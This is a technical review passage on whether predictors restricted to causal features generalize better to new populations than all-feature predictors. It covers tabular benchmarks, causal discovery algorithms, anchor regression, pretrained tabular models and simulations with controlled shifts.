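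CausIRL enforces this last kind of invariance. If one state has older residents than another, a model can achieve this invariance by discarding age, even when age has the same effect on the target in both states. A census table contains causes, effects and other correlates, so a single rule is unlikely to suit them all. Behnam and Wang propose a method that infers the structure from the data, but the tests described in their abstract use synthetic data, semi-synthetic data and images, not real tables from different populations.

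Some methods that Nastl and Hardt did not try may be exceptions. In *Boosted Control Functions*, Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) designed one for hidden confounding and report that, on synthetic and real-world data, it generalizes well compared with ordinary training. It would be worth testing on the eight tasks.

### Searching for causes with Invariant Causal Prediction

Peters and colleagues introduced Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP) in 2016. It turns the invariance argument into a search for the *causal parents* of the target, meaning its direct causes:

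1. Take a set of columns and test whether the target, given those columns, behaves the same way in every training domain.
2. Repeat the test for the other sets of columns, and keep every set that passes.
3. Return only the columns that belong to all the passing sets.

If {age, occupation} and {age, occupation, hours} are the only sets to pass, ICP returns their intersection, age and occupation. Taking the intersection makes ICP cautious, because as long as the set of true parents passes, the output cannot include any variable outside that set.

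Godon and colleagues note that the guarantee requires the independences in the data to match those in the causal graph, in addition to the familiar condition that the domain must not influence the target directly. The computation needed to test every set also grows quickly, because p columns form 2^p sets, or about 8.4 million for the 23 columns of the income task and 18 quadrillion for the 54 of the voting task. Nastl and Hardt used a version of ICP with boosting, presumably to narrow down the candidates first. Godon and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by assuming that the target follows from simple rules joined by "and" or "or". They report that their method tends to find more causal parents in real data than the algorithm it extends, but this does not establish that it predicts better in new populations.

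ICP was suitable for six tasks but returned causal parents in only one, unemployment. In the voting task, it found no causal predictors. In the other four (food stamps, income, College Scorecard and readmission), it rejected every set of predictors it tested.

The two parents ICP returned for unemployment were the person's relationship to the reference person and whether the person had worked in the last week. The second is nearly part of the definition of unemployment, so it cannot be a cause. If ICP had accepted the set of true parents, it could not have returned this variable. Either some causes are missing from the table, or another of ICP's assumptions failed.

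An effect can pass an invariance test if it arises in the same way everywhere, as "worked last week" does by definition.

### The PC and FCI algorithms

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, needs no separate domains. It infers a causal graph from which columns are independent of each other:

1. Link every pair of columns.
2. Remove the link between two columns if they are independent, either outright or among rows with the same values in some other columns.
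3. Suppose A and B are both linked to C but not to each other. If A and B became independent without holding C fixed, point both arrows at C.
4. Add any other arrows whose direction follows from these, and leave the remaining links undirected.

For example, if age and sex are independent but both are linked to income, step 3 makes them parents of income. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2022) notes that finding the undirected links takes most of the computation.

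PC assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the columns. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) drops this assumption. It runs further tests, and its graph can show that two columns share a hidden cause or that the data do not determine the direction. An arrow from FCI is therefore a stronger claim than one from PC.

Nastl and Hardt ran PC and FCI on 14 tasks, leaving out the two intensive-care tasks because of the computation they required. PC returned parents in four tasks and FCI in one.

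| Task | Algorithm | Parents returned | Label given by Nastl and Hardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | PC | Presence and age of children | Arguably causal |
| | | Public health coverage | No causal role |
| Income | PC | Age | Causal |
| | | Weekly hours; occupation | Arguably causal |
| | | Insurance through an employer | No causal role |
| Unemployment | PC | Occupation | Arguably causal |
| | | Worked last week | Anti-causal |
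| Diabetes | PC and FCI | High blood pressure | Anti-causal |

(In their main text, Nastl and Hardt describe the second parent of unemployment as the number of weeks worked in the past year, but the code in their results stands for "worked last week".)

High blood pressure is the most surprising output, because Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect of diabetes. PC may have returned it because the age column is missing, but FCI, which allows for hidden causes of this kind, returned it too. The output may be partly right. The target is a diabetes diagnosis, and treatment for high blood pressure, like insurance, brings people into more contact with doctors. Some blood-pressure drugs also raise blood sugar.

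The column predicts little by itself, since even all six anti-causal columns together did not detectably beat the constant predictor in domain. Nastl and Hardt count the FCI result as matching the hand-picked causal features, but in this task that probably means matching a near-constant predictor. The parents found by PC matched the causal features in one of four tasks, and those found by ICP did so in its only task. The arguably causal features Pareto-dominated the algorithms' choices every time.

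### Mixed columns and terabytes of memory

PC and FCI are awkward to use on survey data because the standard independence tests are designed for columns of a single type, and these tables mix yes-or-no answers, categories and continuous numbers. Nastl and Hardt therefore grouped the values in each continuous column into five bins.

Binning can create false links. Suppose diet affects diabetes only through body mass index (BMI). Diet and diabetes would then be independent among people with exactly the same BMI. But within a wide band of BMI, people with worse diets still tend to be heavier, so the test detects a dependence and PC keeps a direct link between diet and diabetes.

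A test that holds many columns fixed can easily make the opposite error, missing a real connection, because it splits the rows into many small groups. Four columns with five bins each produce 625 groups, and eight produce 390,625, which is more than the number of rows in the data used for the search.

PC can return "no causal parents" even when it finds columns related to the target. If it cannot determine the direction of a link, neither column counts as a parent of the other.

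Nastl and Hardt also considered score-matching methods, which infer the causal order from the slope of the data's estimated log density. The implementation they tried stores a value for every pair of rows and every feature, so it would have needed more than 3 terabytes of memory for the income task, which has 121,154 validation rows.

They fell back on random samples of 1,000 rows for diabetes, income and unemployment. One method, SCORE, failed on all three because a step in its computation did not converge. The other, DAS, found no parents for diabetes or income and only one for unemployment, being born in South Dakota. That result is almost certainly noise, because at an unemployment rate of about 3.4%, such a sample contains about 34 unemployed people and probably only a handful of people from South Dakota.

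### What the failures imply about true causes

These results do not show that the true causal parents would predict badly in a new domain, because no algorithm was shown to have found them. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* shows that different discovery algorithms can return different causal models, and that even small differences between the models can change the conclusions drawn from them. For unemployment, for example, PC and ICP agree on one parent and disagree on the other.

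Nastl and Hardt claim only that neither their own selection of features nor an algorithm's ever did better than the full set. This is useful evidence for practitioners, who have no better way to identify causal features. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because experts and algorithms can both select only from the causes recorded in the dataset.

The four rejections by ICP are more direct evidence about the theory. They suggest that no set of columns it considered had a stable relationship with the target even among the training domains, as one would expect if important causes are missing or mechanisms differ between places. However, the original form of ICP assumes linear relationships. If income rises with age and then falls, a straight line fitted to a state with a young population will differ from one fitted to a state with an older population, even though the true curve is the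 same in both.

In large samples, ICP is also very sensitive to small differences between environments. With 121,154 rows spread evenly over eight census divisions, a difference of just over one percentage point between two divisions can be statistically significant. A relationship can fail such a test even when its variation would change almost no predictions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies the opposite problem, that a truly invariant relationship may bring little benefit when data are scarce. Simulations can separate these possibilities because their designers know the true parents and decide how much each mechanism changes.

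## Decision trees, neural networks and pretrained tabular models

A column that helps one kind of model may harm another, so the ranking of the feature sets could depend on the learning method. Nastl and Hardt ran 12 methods on every task:

- three kinds of boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones
- six neural networks, including a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes the columns through layers of weighted sums, and three transformers, which learn how strongly the value in one column should affect the use of another
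- three robust methods, which train a network for an unfavourable mix of the training rows instead of the average one

IRM and related methods are among the 11 that ran on only eight tasks. None of the 23 methods is a linear model such as logistic regression, which is still a standard choice in medicine and social science.

### Could some models do better with fewer columns?

A decision tree picks one column at each split and can leave useless columns out. An MLP starts with a weight on every column and has to learn which ones to ignore. The intensive-care tasks have 7,491 columns and perhaps 10,000 training patients, so an MLP could easily fit accidental patterns there, and giving it fewer columns might help.

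Models also differ in how they handle values outside the range of their training data. A tree gives a 95-year-old the same prediction as the oldest patients in its training data, if nothing else about them differs. An MLP usually continues the trend it has learned, which may be more or less accurate. So even though age is a cause of death, it could be a safe feature for one model and a risky one for the other.

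Nastl and Hardt published the accuracies of each model as plots and downloadable tables, but they do not discuss them by model class or count how often a class did better with fewer columns. Their main result does not show this either, because it compares the best models for each feature set, whatever their type. Suppose an MLP scores 74% out of domain with causal features and 72% with all features, while boosted trees score 76% and 79%. The main comparison would then be 76% against 79%, which omits the MLP's better score with causal features.

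The reported findings therefore do not show whether arguably causal features outperform the full set of columns within boosted trees, MLPs, transformers or robust methods. In the slides by Abbavaram and colleagues, arguably causal features led by half a point for the ordinary network, which is only slight evidence that they do. Such an advantage would matter little to someone free to choose any model, since the best model overall did at least as well with all columns, up to error bars. It would matter to a hospital whose software supports only one type of model.

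The choice of model can affect accuracy in a new domain. In the plot for public health coverage, which combines all models and feature sets, accuracy lies between about 78% and 81% in-domain but ranges from roughly 40% to over 60% out-of-domain. In-domain results alone would give a user little warning of this lower and more varied accuracy.

### When the better model in domain is also better elsewhere

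*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 learning methods on 15 tasks. Nastl and Hardt left out one of these tasks, which is about the repayment of home-equity loans. Gardner and colleagues tried 100 settings of each method and kept the one with the best in-domain validation accuracy. Across all tasks and methods, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy were correlated at 0.81.

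If the models for a task lie near an upward-sloping line, the feature set that predicts best in domain will also predict best in the new domain. Suppose that

out-of-domain accuracy = a + b × in-domain accuracy, with b above zero.

The table uses two such lines, one with a = 10 and b = 0.8 and the other with a = −25 and b = 1.2.

| | In-domain | Out-of-domain, b = 0.8 | Shift gap | Out-of-domain, b = 1.2 | Shift gap |
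|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal features | 75% | 70% | −5 points | 65% | −10 points |
| All features | 85% | 78% | −7 points | 77% | −8 points |

All features win out of domain on both lines. The slope decides only which predictor loses more accuracy on the way.

This reasoning assumes that predictors using either feature set lie on the same line. In the worked example with columns X and S they do not, because a change in S affects only one of the predictors. Gardner and colleagues varied the learning method but not the columns, so their correlation cannot show whether using causal features would move a model off the line. Nastl and Hardt tested this directly and found no task where the causal predictor moved far enough off the line to perform better.

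The correlation also mixes differences between tasks with differences between models. Predicting unemployment is easy in both domains because few people are unemployed, and predicting readmission is hard in both. These differences between tasks would produce a high correlation even if the ranking of models within each task were random. Gardner and colleagues report that in-domain accuracy and the change in the label distribution together explain over 99% of the variance in out-of-domain accuracy. But if out-of-domain accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks and models, an unexplained 0.7% of the variance leaves typical errors of about 1.3 points. In the diabetes task, the best and worst feature sets differ by only about one point.

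### Robust methods against ordinary ones

No method in TableShift consistently beat boosted trees. Several of the robust methods had smaller shift gaps, but Gardner and colleagues found that these tended to come from lower in-domain accuracy rather than higher out-of-domain accuracy. Methods designed for changes in the label distribution often lowered both.

Some of the deficit may come from the networks rather than the robust objective. Gardner and colleagues applied the distributionally robust methods to MLPs, which may be weaker than boosted trees on a given table to begin with. Their first tests of robust objectives with more specialised networks did not change the overall findings, but they consider a fuller evaluation necessary.

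### More data can break the relation

With very large training sets, a model can improve in domain while getting worse elsewhere. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) covers eight prediction tasks, including flight delays, bank fraud and delivery times. The study kept the columns and test rows fixed and increased the training data from 10,000 rows to as many as ten million. On most tasks, however, more data also improved predictions on the shifted test rows.

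The exceptions depended on how the models were selected. When tuning and early stopping used in-domain validation rows, adding data beyond around a million rows made MLPs better in domain but worse out of domain on several tasks. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, was less sensitive and mostly showed smaller gains or a mild decline. When the validation rows came from the shifted data, out-of-domain performance generally held steady or improved.

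Rubachev and colleagues trained MLPs with between about ten thousand and ten million parameters. Larger networks did better on in-domain tests, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On shifted data, increasing the network beyond a moderate size brought little or no consistent benefit.

This matters for the 2024 comparison because Nastl and Hardt also selected models by in-domain accuracy, and at least five of their tasks have more than a million rows in total. Some of their models may have fitted the training domains too closely. That could have hurt the all-feature predictors most, since they had more columns to fit. Rubachev and colleagues did not vary the feature set, so their results cannot confirm this. Nastl and Hardt left validation rows unused in each test domain, and selecting models on those rows would show whether the feature sets still rank in the same order, although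 a real user could do this only with some labelled data from the new population.

### Models pretrained on simulated tables

The 2024 study did not include pretrained tabular models, which are transformers trained in advance on a large collection of tables. For a new task, the user supplies labelled rows as context, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training. TabPFN, one of the best-known examples, was trained on simulated tables.

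In *LimiX* (2025), a team from Stable AI and Tsinghua University describes a model whose training tables come from causal graphs:

1. A program draws a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects.
2. It draws values for the variables without causes and computes the others by following the arrows.
3. It keeps some of the variables as the columns of a table.
4. It hides between 10% and 40% of the cells, and the model learns to fill them in from the visible cells and from other rows of the same table.

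The LimiX team reports consistent gains over boosted trees and other pretrained models on a range of problems, including prediction under distribution shift. They argue that filling in many different gaps forces the model to learn stable relations between variables instead of "brittle decision boundaries".

However, LimiX is not a causal predictor in the sense of the 2024 study, even though its training data come from causal graphs. A hidden cell may belong to a cause, and the model then has to infer it from its effects. Training therefore rewards the use of any informative column, whatever its causal role. The context rows and the rows to be completed also come from the same table, so training does not obviously discourage the model from relying on a column whose meaning might change in another population.

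LimiX does not restrict its predictions to the causes of the target, so good results under shift would be compatible with the finding that all-feature predictors do at least as well as causal ones. Such results would not prove that the causal graphs were responsible, since the architecture and the amount of training could also matter. Pretraining the same model on simulated tables without causal structure could test this. Comparing feature sets would be easier, because a pretrained model can use the causal, arguably causal and full sets of columns in turn without retraining.

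### When the mix of groups changes

Pretrained models can fail badly when the mix of groups in a population changes. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested version 3 of TabPFN on simulated data with four groups. Two groups each made up 45% of the training rows and the other two 5% each, but all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups and was about 31% in the worst group.

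TabPFN gives each context row a weight, and its predicted probability for a label is the total weight of the rows with that label. For a typical test row from a large group, 97% of the weight went to context rows from the same group. For a typical test row from a small group, only 23% did, so the prediction depended mostly on rows from other groups.

Kim and colleagues retrained only the 8,320 parameters that adjust these weights, or 0.016% of the model. They estimated the groups from the data, since a user may not know them. After retraining, the share of weight from a row's own group rose to 56% for the small groups and fell to 64% for the large ones. On five real benchmarks, the adapted model had substantially higher average accuracy in the worst group than the original TabPFN, and its mean accuracy across groups remained competitive.

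They did not compare causal features with all features, but their setting suggests why extra columns might help. An unrecorded group acts like the hidden confounder U in the first section, so a column that reveals someone's group can improve the prediction even if it has no effect on the target.

Adding examples from the new population does not fully solve the problem either. Rubachev and colleagues added validation rows that resembled the shifted test data to the context of pretrained models. This improved predictions, but in tests with stronger shifts, performance still declined as the number of ordinary training rows grew. Newer models, such as TabPFN 3.5, generally benefited more consistently from large contexts than TabPFN 3.

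### Building new columns with a causal graph

CAFE uses causal information about the particular table at hand. Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, designed it to construct new features from existing columns, for example by multiplying weekly hours by weeks worked. An algorithm called NOTEARS first estimates a causal graph and sorts the columns into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and others. Three programs then learn by trial and error to choose a group of columns, an operation and, where needed, a second group to combine with the first. Their reward is

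ΔV × (1 + αΨ) + diversity bonus − complexity penalty.

ΔV is the change in the validation score, α sets the strength of the causal bonus, and Ψ is larger when the new features rely more on direct causes. The bonus favours causes but leaves the other columns available. (Malarkkan and colleagues write that the factor also softens losses. As defined it enlarges them, because it multiplies a negative ΔV by a number above 1.)

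CAFE was tested on Folktables, the census tasks behind four of the 16 comparisons. It kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its in-domain performance when models moved from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. GRFG, a similar method without causal guidance, did worse than using the original columns in two of these three shifts.

A poor model can still keep a high percentage of its performance under shift, just as it can have a small shift gap. CAFE's percentages may not even be high. In TableShift's income task, tuned boosted trees on the original columns lost only 1.25 points from an in-domain accuracy of about 83%, so they kept 98.5% of it. CAFE's percentages alone are therefore no evidence of unusual robustness, though this comparison doesn't show that CAFE is worse, because the two tests use different states and measures.

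The Folktables results compare CAFE with other ways of building features and with the original columns, but not with a model restricted to causes. They suggest that causal guidance may lead to better new features than a search based on correlations. Malarkkan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the causal information when they replaced the causal groups with correlation-based groups. The score fell by 8.0% on a wine-quality dataset and 3.0% on Boston house prices, but both tests used ordinary held-out rows rather than a new population.

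CAFE's results therefore do not conflict with those of Nastl and Hardt, who tested models without access to the other columns. Running CAFE's search on the estimated direct causes alone, and again on all columns without the causal bonus, would separate the effect of guidance from the effect of exclusion. It would be more useful to compare the versions' scores in Texas or Ohio than the share of its Californian score that each version kept.

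## Simulations in which the strength of the shift is controlled

In a simulation, researchers choose the causal graph, the variable that shifts and the size of the shift, none of which they control in census, health and survey data. They can then look for the shift size at which a predictor restricted to causal features starts to outperform one that uses every feature.

### Shifting one part of the graph at a time

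Nastl and Hardt generated data from a known causal graph that included causes and effects of the target, as well as confounders. The mechanisms were either linear, with random weights between −1 and 1, or randomly initialised neural networks. All noise was standard normal, and the task was to predict whether the target was above zero.

They trained models on 1,000 rows and tested them on 1,000 rows from a version of the same graph with a constant added to the target, the features or the confounders. The constant ranged from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, so the largest shift was ten times the standard deviation of the noise. They used logistic regression, which was missing from the 16-task comparison, on both kinds of data, and a neural network on the neural-network data.

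Predictors using all features had the best out-of-domain accuracy, except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features. In that case, predictors restricted to causal features did better. Nastl and Hardt show this crossover in plots of example runs but do not report how strong the shift typically has to be for it to occur.

A small linear example shows why the location of the shift matters so much. Let U be a hidden confounder, X a cause of the target Y, and S an effect of it:

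X = U + noise, Y = X + U + noise, S = Y + noise.

U and all the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best causal predictor in the training domain is 1.5X, and the best all-feature predictor is 0.6X + 0.6S. The table gives their mean squared errors after a constant t is added to one of the variables.

| Variable shifted by t | Causal predictor | All-feature predictor |
|---|---|---|
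| Hidden confounder U | 1.5 + 0.25t² | 0.6 + 0.04t² |
| Cause X | 1.5 + 0.25t² | 0.6 + 0.04t² |
| Target Y | 1.5 + t² | 0.6 + 0.16t² |
| Effect S | 1.5 | 0.6 + 0.36t² |

In the first three rows, the all-feature predictor has lower error than the causal predictor at every shift strength. S rises with Y regardless of what made Y rise, so including S corrects part of the error. Even a shift in X, the cause it uses, hurts the causal predictor. Its coefficient on X is 1.5, larger than X's true effect of 1, because X is also a proxy for U, and a shift in X alone breaks that link. The causal predictor does better only in the last row, once t exceeds about 1.58.

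In classification, some large shifts especially favour predictors that use effects of Y. If Y rises by 10 in this example, nearly every label becomes positive. S rises too, so the all-feature predictor correctly outputs "positive" for almost every row. The causal predictor uses only X, which has not changed, and still outputs "negative" for about half of the rows.

These shifts only add a constant, so they never weaken or reverse the relationship between an effect and the target, as happens with the coloured digits and with column S in the two-column example. The simulations cover only one family of shifts, and in another a causal predictor might overtake other predictors at a weaker shift.

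### Anchor regression as a compromise

Nastl and Hardt modelled their simulations on those of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, whose method, anchor regression, lets a modeller choose a predictor between the two extremes. An *anchor* is a recorded variable that drives differences in the data and that the other variables do not influence, such as the domain a row comes from. With the domain as the anchor, let r be a predictor's error on a row and r̄ its average error in that row's domain. Anchor regression minimises

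$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r^{\,2}\big]$$

At γ = 1 this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between domains. For linear models, the solution minimizes the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those in training and up to √γ times as large.

To see the trade-off, remove the confounder, so that Y = X + noise and S = Y + noise. In two equally large training domains, S is also shifted by +1 and −1. The best anchor predictor then puts a weight of 1/(2 + γ) on S and the remaining weight on X. Its mean squared error depends on the shift t of S in the new domain:

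| Predictor | Weight on S | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 8 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Causal predictor, γ → ∞ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anchor regression with γ = 8 beats the other two for shifts between about 1.6 and 4.2. A small weight on S keeps some of the information in S and limits the damage if S shifts. The modeller still has to guess how large the next shift will be, and choosing the penalty weight in IRM involves the same difficulty.

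Bühlmann extends the method to nonlinear models and argues that adding this kind of penalty can improve essentially any machine-learning method for regression when data are heterogeneous. In his model, the anchors can act on the features, the hidden variables and the target itself, so it allows shifts that the invariance argument rules out. Under such shifts, a large γ need not lead to the causal predictor. Nastl and Hardt did not include anchor regression among the causal methods they tried on real tasks, so their results do not test Bühlmann's claim.

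### When the hidden confounder shifts

Reddy and colleagues concentrate on one kind of shift, a change in the average of a hidden confounder U. Their basic simulation uses these equations:

X = 0.3U + noise, Y = X − 2U + noise.

The mean of U is −2 and 2 in the two training domains and 0 and 4 in the test domains. If all the noise has a variance of 1, and U also has a variance of 1 within each domain, then Y rises by about 0.45 for each unit of X within a single domain but falls by about 1.07 across the pooled training rows. This is the same kind of reversal as in the first section.

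X averages 1.2 and Y averages −6.8 in the test domain where U averages 4. The pooled regression predicts an average Y of about −1.3, which is 5.5 too high, even though X is a cause of Y and the equation for Y has not changed.

Reddy and colleagues then added up to 20 *proxies*, columns that depend on U but have no effect on Y. Each proxy equals 0.1U plus noise. A single proxy carries very little information about U, but averaging 20 removes much of the noise. Under the same assumptions about variances, a regression on X and all 20 proxies predicts an average of about −3.5 in that test domain, which reduces the error from 5.5 to 3.3.

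Adding proxies reduced the error, as did making a single proxy less noisy. The error also fell in a version with 20 hidden confounders and a proxy for each. Similar tests with nonlinear equations, a neural network and boosted trees gave better results when the values of U in the training and test domains overlapped more. Proxies produced the largest gains when there was little overlap.

They also tried giving the model summary statistics of X for each domain, such as the mean and quantiles. These help because a domain's average X provides some information about its average U. A user could calculate them for a new domain from unlabelled rows, but they helped less than a good proxy.

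In all of these simulations, each proxy depends on U in the same way in every domain. This matters a great deal when a model combines many weak columns. If all 20 proxies also moved by about 0.3 in the wrong direction in the last test domain, their errors would add up, and the regression on X alone would become the better predictor. A change in how a group of related survey questions is asked might cause such a shift.

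The theory behind these results needs more caution than the simulations do. Reddy and colleagues derive a formula from which they conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each domain. Let Z be the features a model has learned, E the domain, and I the *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. When the features cause the target, the proof relies on

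I(Z; E | Y) ≥ I(Z; E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | Z).

But I(Z; E | Y) − I(Z; E) always equals I(Y; E | Z) − I(Y; E). The first inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the second at most zero, so both can hold only if it is zero. Hidden confounding does not guarantee this.

### Varying the share of causal columns

Most of the 16 benchmark tasks have no anti-causal columns, and Reddy and colleagues wondered whether this explained why ordinary training did so well against methods designed for shifts. They simulated tables with 50 columns and varied the mix from only effects of the target to only causes. (They define the varied quantity as the ratio of causal to anti-causal columns, but their example of 0.5 has 25 of each, so it must be the share of columns that are causal.)

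The comparison covered nine ordinary methods, nine methods for generalizing to new domains and four robust methods. Each method's score was its out-of-domain accuracy divided by the best accuracy any method reached. The ordinary methods scored higher, even in tables that contained effects of the target, although no method was best in every case.

This makes it less likely that ordinary training succeeded because the data had too few anti-causal columns. It does not show whether a model should use those columns, because every method received all 50 columns. A direct test would train the same ordinary model on only the causal columns at each mix and compare it with one trained on all 50.

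### Using a few labelled rows from the new domain

The simulations so far test models built without any labels from the new population. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* considers a user who has many labelled rows from the old population and a few from the new one, which the 16-task study did not allow. The user starts with several candidate sets of columns, fits a linear regression on each set using the old data, and uses the new rows to decide which regressions to trust.

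The example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise.

The noise again has a variance of 1. In the new population, both causes and the first symptom shift by t, while the second symptom arises exactly as before. The expected squared errors are:

| Columns used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
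|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable symptom X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The predictor that uses all four columns is best up to a shift of about 1.22. The causal predictor beats it only above about 2.45 and is never the best choice, because adding the stable symptom halves its error at every shift strength. In this example, dropping only the column whose mechanism changed works better than dropping every column that is not a cause.

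Finding that column from the training data alone may be impossible. If two training domains differ only in X₁, every set that includes X₁ looks invariant, and Invariant Causal Prediction returns the intersection of those sets, which is X₁ alone. A model that uses only X₁ does not correct for a shift in X₂, so its error grows without limit as that shift gets stronger. IRM and REx do no better, since both give the same solution as ordinary training on all four columns.

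A few labelled rows from the new population can help with the choice. The proposed procedure has these steps:

1. Split the new rows in half, and fit a regression to the first half alone.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from that regression's. If none survive, use that regression.
3. Combine the surviving candidates into one predictor, using the second half.
4. Discard candidates that are too far from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes.

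The second step guards against *negative transfer*, in which old data make the result worse than the new rows would alone.

The number of new rows this takes depends on the *margin* Δ, the difference in expected error between the best candidate and a worse one in the new population. If the old data are plentiful and the best candidate is accurate enough, about log(K)/Δ rows suffice, where K is the number of candidates that survive the second step. For two candidates, this rate can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because with fewer than about 1/Δ rows no method can reliably avoid an additional error of order Δ.

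Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.1 requires about 10 rows and a margin of 0.01 about 100. Keeping the candidate with the lowest error on the new rows might take about 1/Δ² rows, or 100 and 10,000 for these margins. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of rows that grows slightly faster than the number of columns, so a table with 200 columns might need about a thousand labelled rows before the guarantee applies.

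Strong shifts make it easier to choose between candidate predictors. In a linear model without hidden confounding, when a shift of strength t adds to the features but not directly to the target, candidates with an invariant relationship to the target have the same error at every t. The error of almost any other candidate grows with t², and so does the gap between the two errors. Causal knowledge also helps by reducing the number of candidates to compare.

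Simulations of the skin-cancer example used 1,000 old rows and four or eight new ones. With small shifts, the procedure kept the model with all four columns, and with large shifts it chose the causes and the stable symptom. With intermediate shifts, four new rows were too few to rule out bad candidates, so the error rose above that of the stable set, and it rose more when there were more candidates. Using eight new rows reduced this problem considerably.

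The study also tested the procedure on sensor readings from a laboratory light tunnel and on measurements of gene activity. Invariant Causal Prediction accepted no set of columns for the gene data, as in four of the six survey, college and hospital tasks. The study attributes this to the many hidden variables in the system, and used all 512 possible sets of the nine predictor genes instead.

### When the causal predictor wins

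| Simulation or example | Condition for the causal predictor to beat all features |
|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | A strong shift falls only on effects of the target |
| Anchor regression example | The effect shifts by more than 2, twice as far as in training |
| Shifting confounder with 20 proxies | The proxies also shift together in the wrong direction |
| Skin-cancer example | One symptom shifts by more than 2.45, and the user cannot tell which one is stable |

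The first condition is stricter than it has to be, because several parts of the graph can shift at once. In the example with U, X, Y and S, if the hidden confounder and the effect both rise by t, their influences on the all-feature predictor partly cancel, and it has lower error than the causal predictor at every strength. If the effect instead falls by t while the confounder rises by t, the causal predictor has lower error once t passes about 1.52, even though its error is also growing. Which model does better therefore depends on which mechanisms change and whether the resulting errors cancel or add up, as well as on the strength of the shift.

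## Which shifts the benchmarks contain

The causal predictor won most clearly in simulations where an effect of the target shifted strongly. If the 16 tasks contain no such shift, their result may reflect the choice of shifts as much as any weakness of causal prediction.

### Splits by a single attribute

Most tasks hold out one or a few values of a single recorded attribute, such as region, race, insurance type or citizenship. The held-out rows come from the same source as the rest, so they share the same questions, answer coding and usually the same range of years.

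This design leaves out several changes that may occur after a model is put into use. A hospital may replace its record system, an agency may reword a question, and people may learn which answers lead to a favorable prediction. Laws can also change what an answer means. Between 2020 and 2023, a federal pandemic rule kept most people on Medicaid even if their income rose, so coverage became weaker evidence of a low income. Splitting the data by region over the same years does not isolate a change like this.

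Many splits change a cause of the outcome that the table omits. This cause is race in the diabetes task, body mass index in the hypertension task and education in the unemployment task. In the public health insurance task it is disability, which can itself qualify a person for coverage. In the childhood-lead task it is poverty, because poorer families more often live in old housing with lead paint. The sepsis task tests on patients who have spent more than 47 hours in intensive care. They have neither died nor recovered enough to leave, so they probably differ from other patients in ways the columns do not capture.

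These splits break the condition that differences between domains must not directly affect the target. Let A be the held-out attribute. A split compares P(Y | x, A = a) with P(Y | x, A = b), and the two agree for every x only if A carries no information about the target beyond the columns x. Extra columns often bring a table closer to this. Body mass index reveals a lot about blood pressure when a model knows only age and sex, and somewhat less when it also knows diet and exercise. (An effect of both A and the target can do the opposite, as with Medicaid rules that differ by state.)

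Training data may not reveal the problem. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, point out that an incomplete set of causes can have the same relationship with the target in every training domain and still fail in a new one if the omitted causes shift there. In the diabetes task, for example, race does not vary in the training data because every respondent is White.

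The causal guarantee concerns the population where a predictor does worst, but the diabetes task pools several racial groups into one test domain, and the homework task pools ten schools. A severe failure in one small group might barely change the average. Salaudeen and Koyejo found that their own causal method was competitive with others in average accuracy but better in the worst domain. Reporting the worst group within each pooled test domain would make the 16-task comparison a closer test of the guarantee.

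### What the shift measurements show

Nastl and Hardt scored each task for three kinds of shift, using code based on an unpublished script by Gardner and colleagues. The table lists the tasks in order of concept shift.

| Task | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead | 1.30 | 0.01 | 0.0026 |
| Hypertension | 4.69 | 0.04 | 0.0022 |
| Diabetes | 12.28 | 0.10 | 0.0332 |
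| Readmission | 42.37 | 1.30 | 0.0060 |
| Income | 30.60 | 1.40 | 0.0060 |
| Voting | 13.60 | 2.23 | 0.0025 |
| Utilization | 66.28 | 4.01 | 0.0013 |
| Public coverage | 5.79 | 4.06 | 0.1701 |
| Sepsis | 6,610 | 8.44 | 0.0040 |
| Food stamps | 14.20 | 641 | 0.0008 |
| ASSISTments | 24,055 | 1,137 | 0.0670 |
| College Scorecard | 43,566 | 2,117 | 0.0337 |
| Poverty | 6.3 million | 5.8 million | 0.0751 |
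| Unemployment | 75.47 | 13.4 million | 0.0003 |
| Hospital mortality | 64.5 billion | 42.6 billion | 0.0015 |
| Length of intensive-care stay | 56.4 billion | 47.0 billion | 0.0033 |

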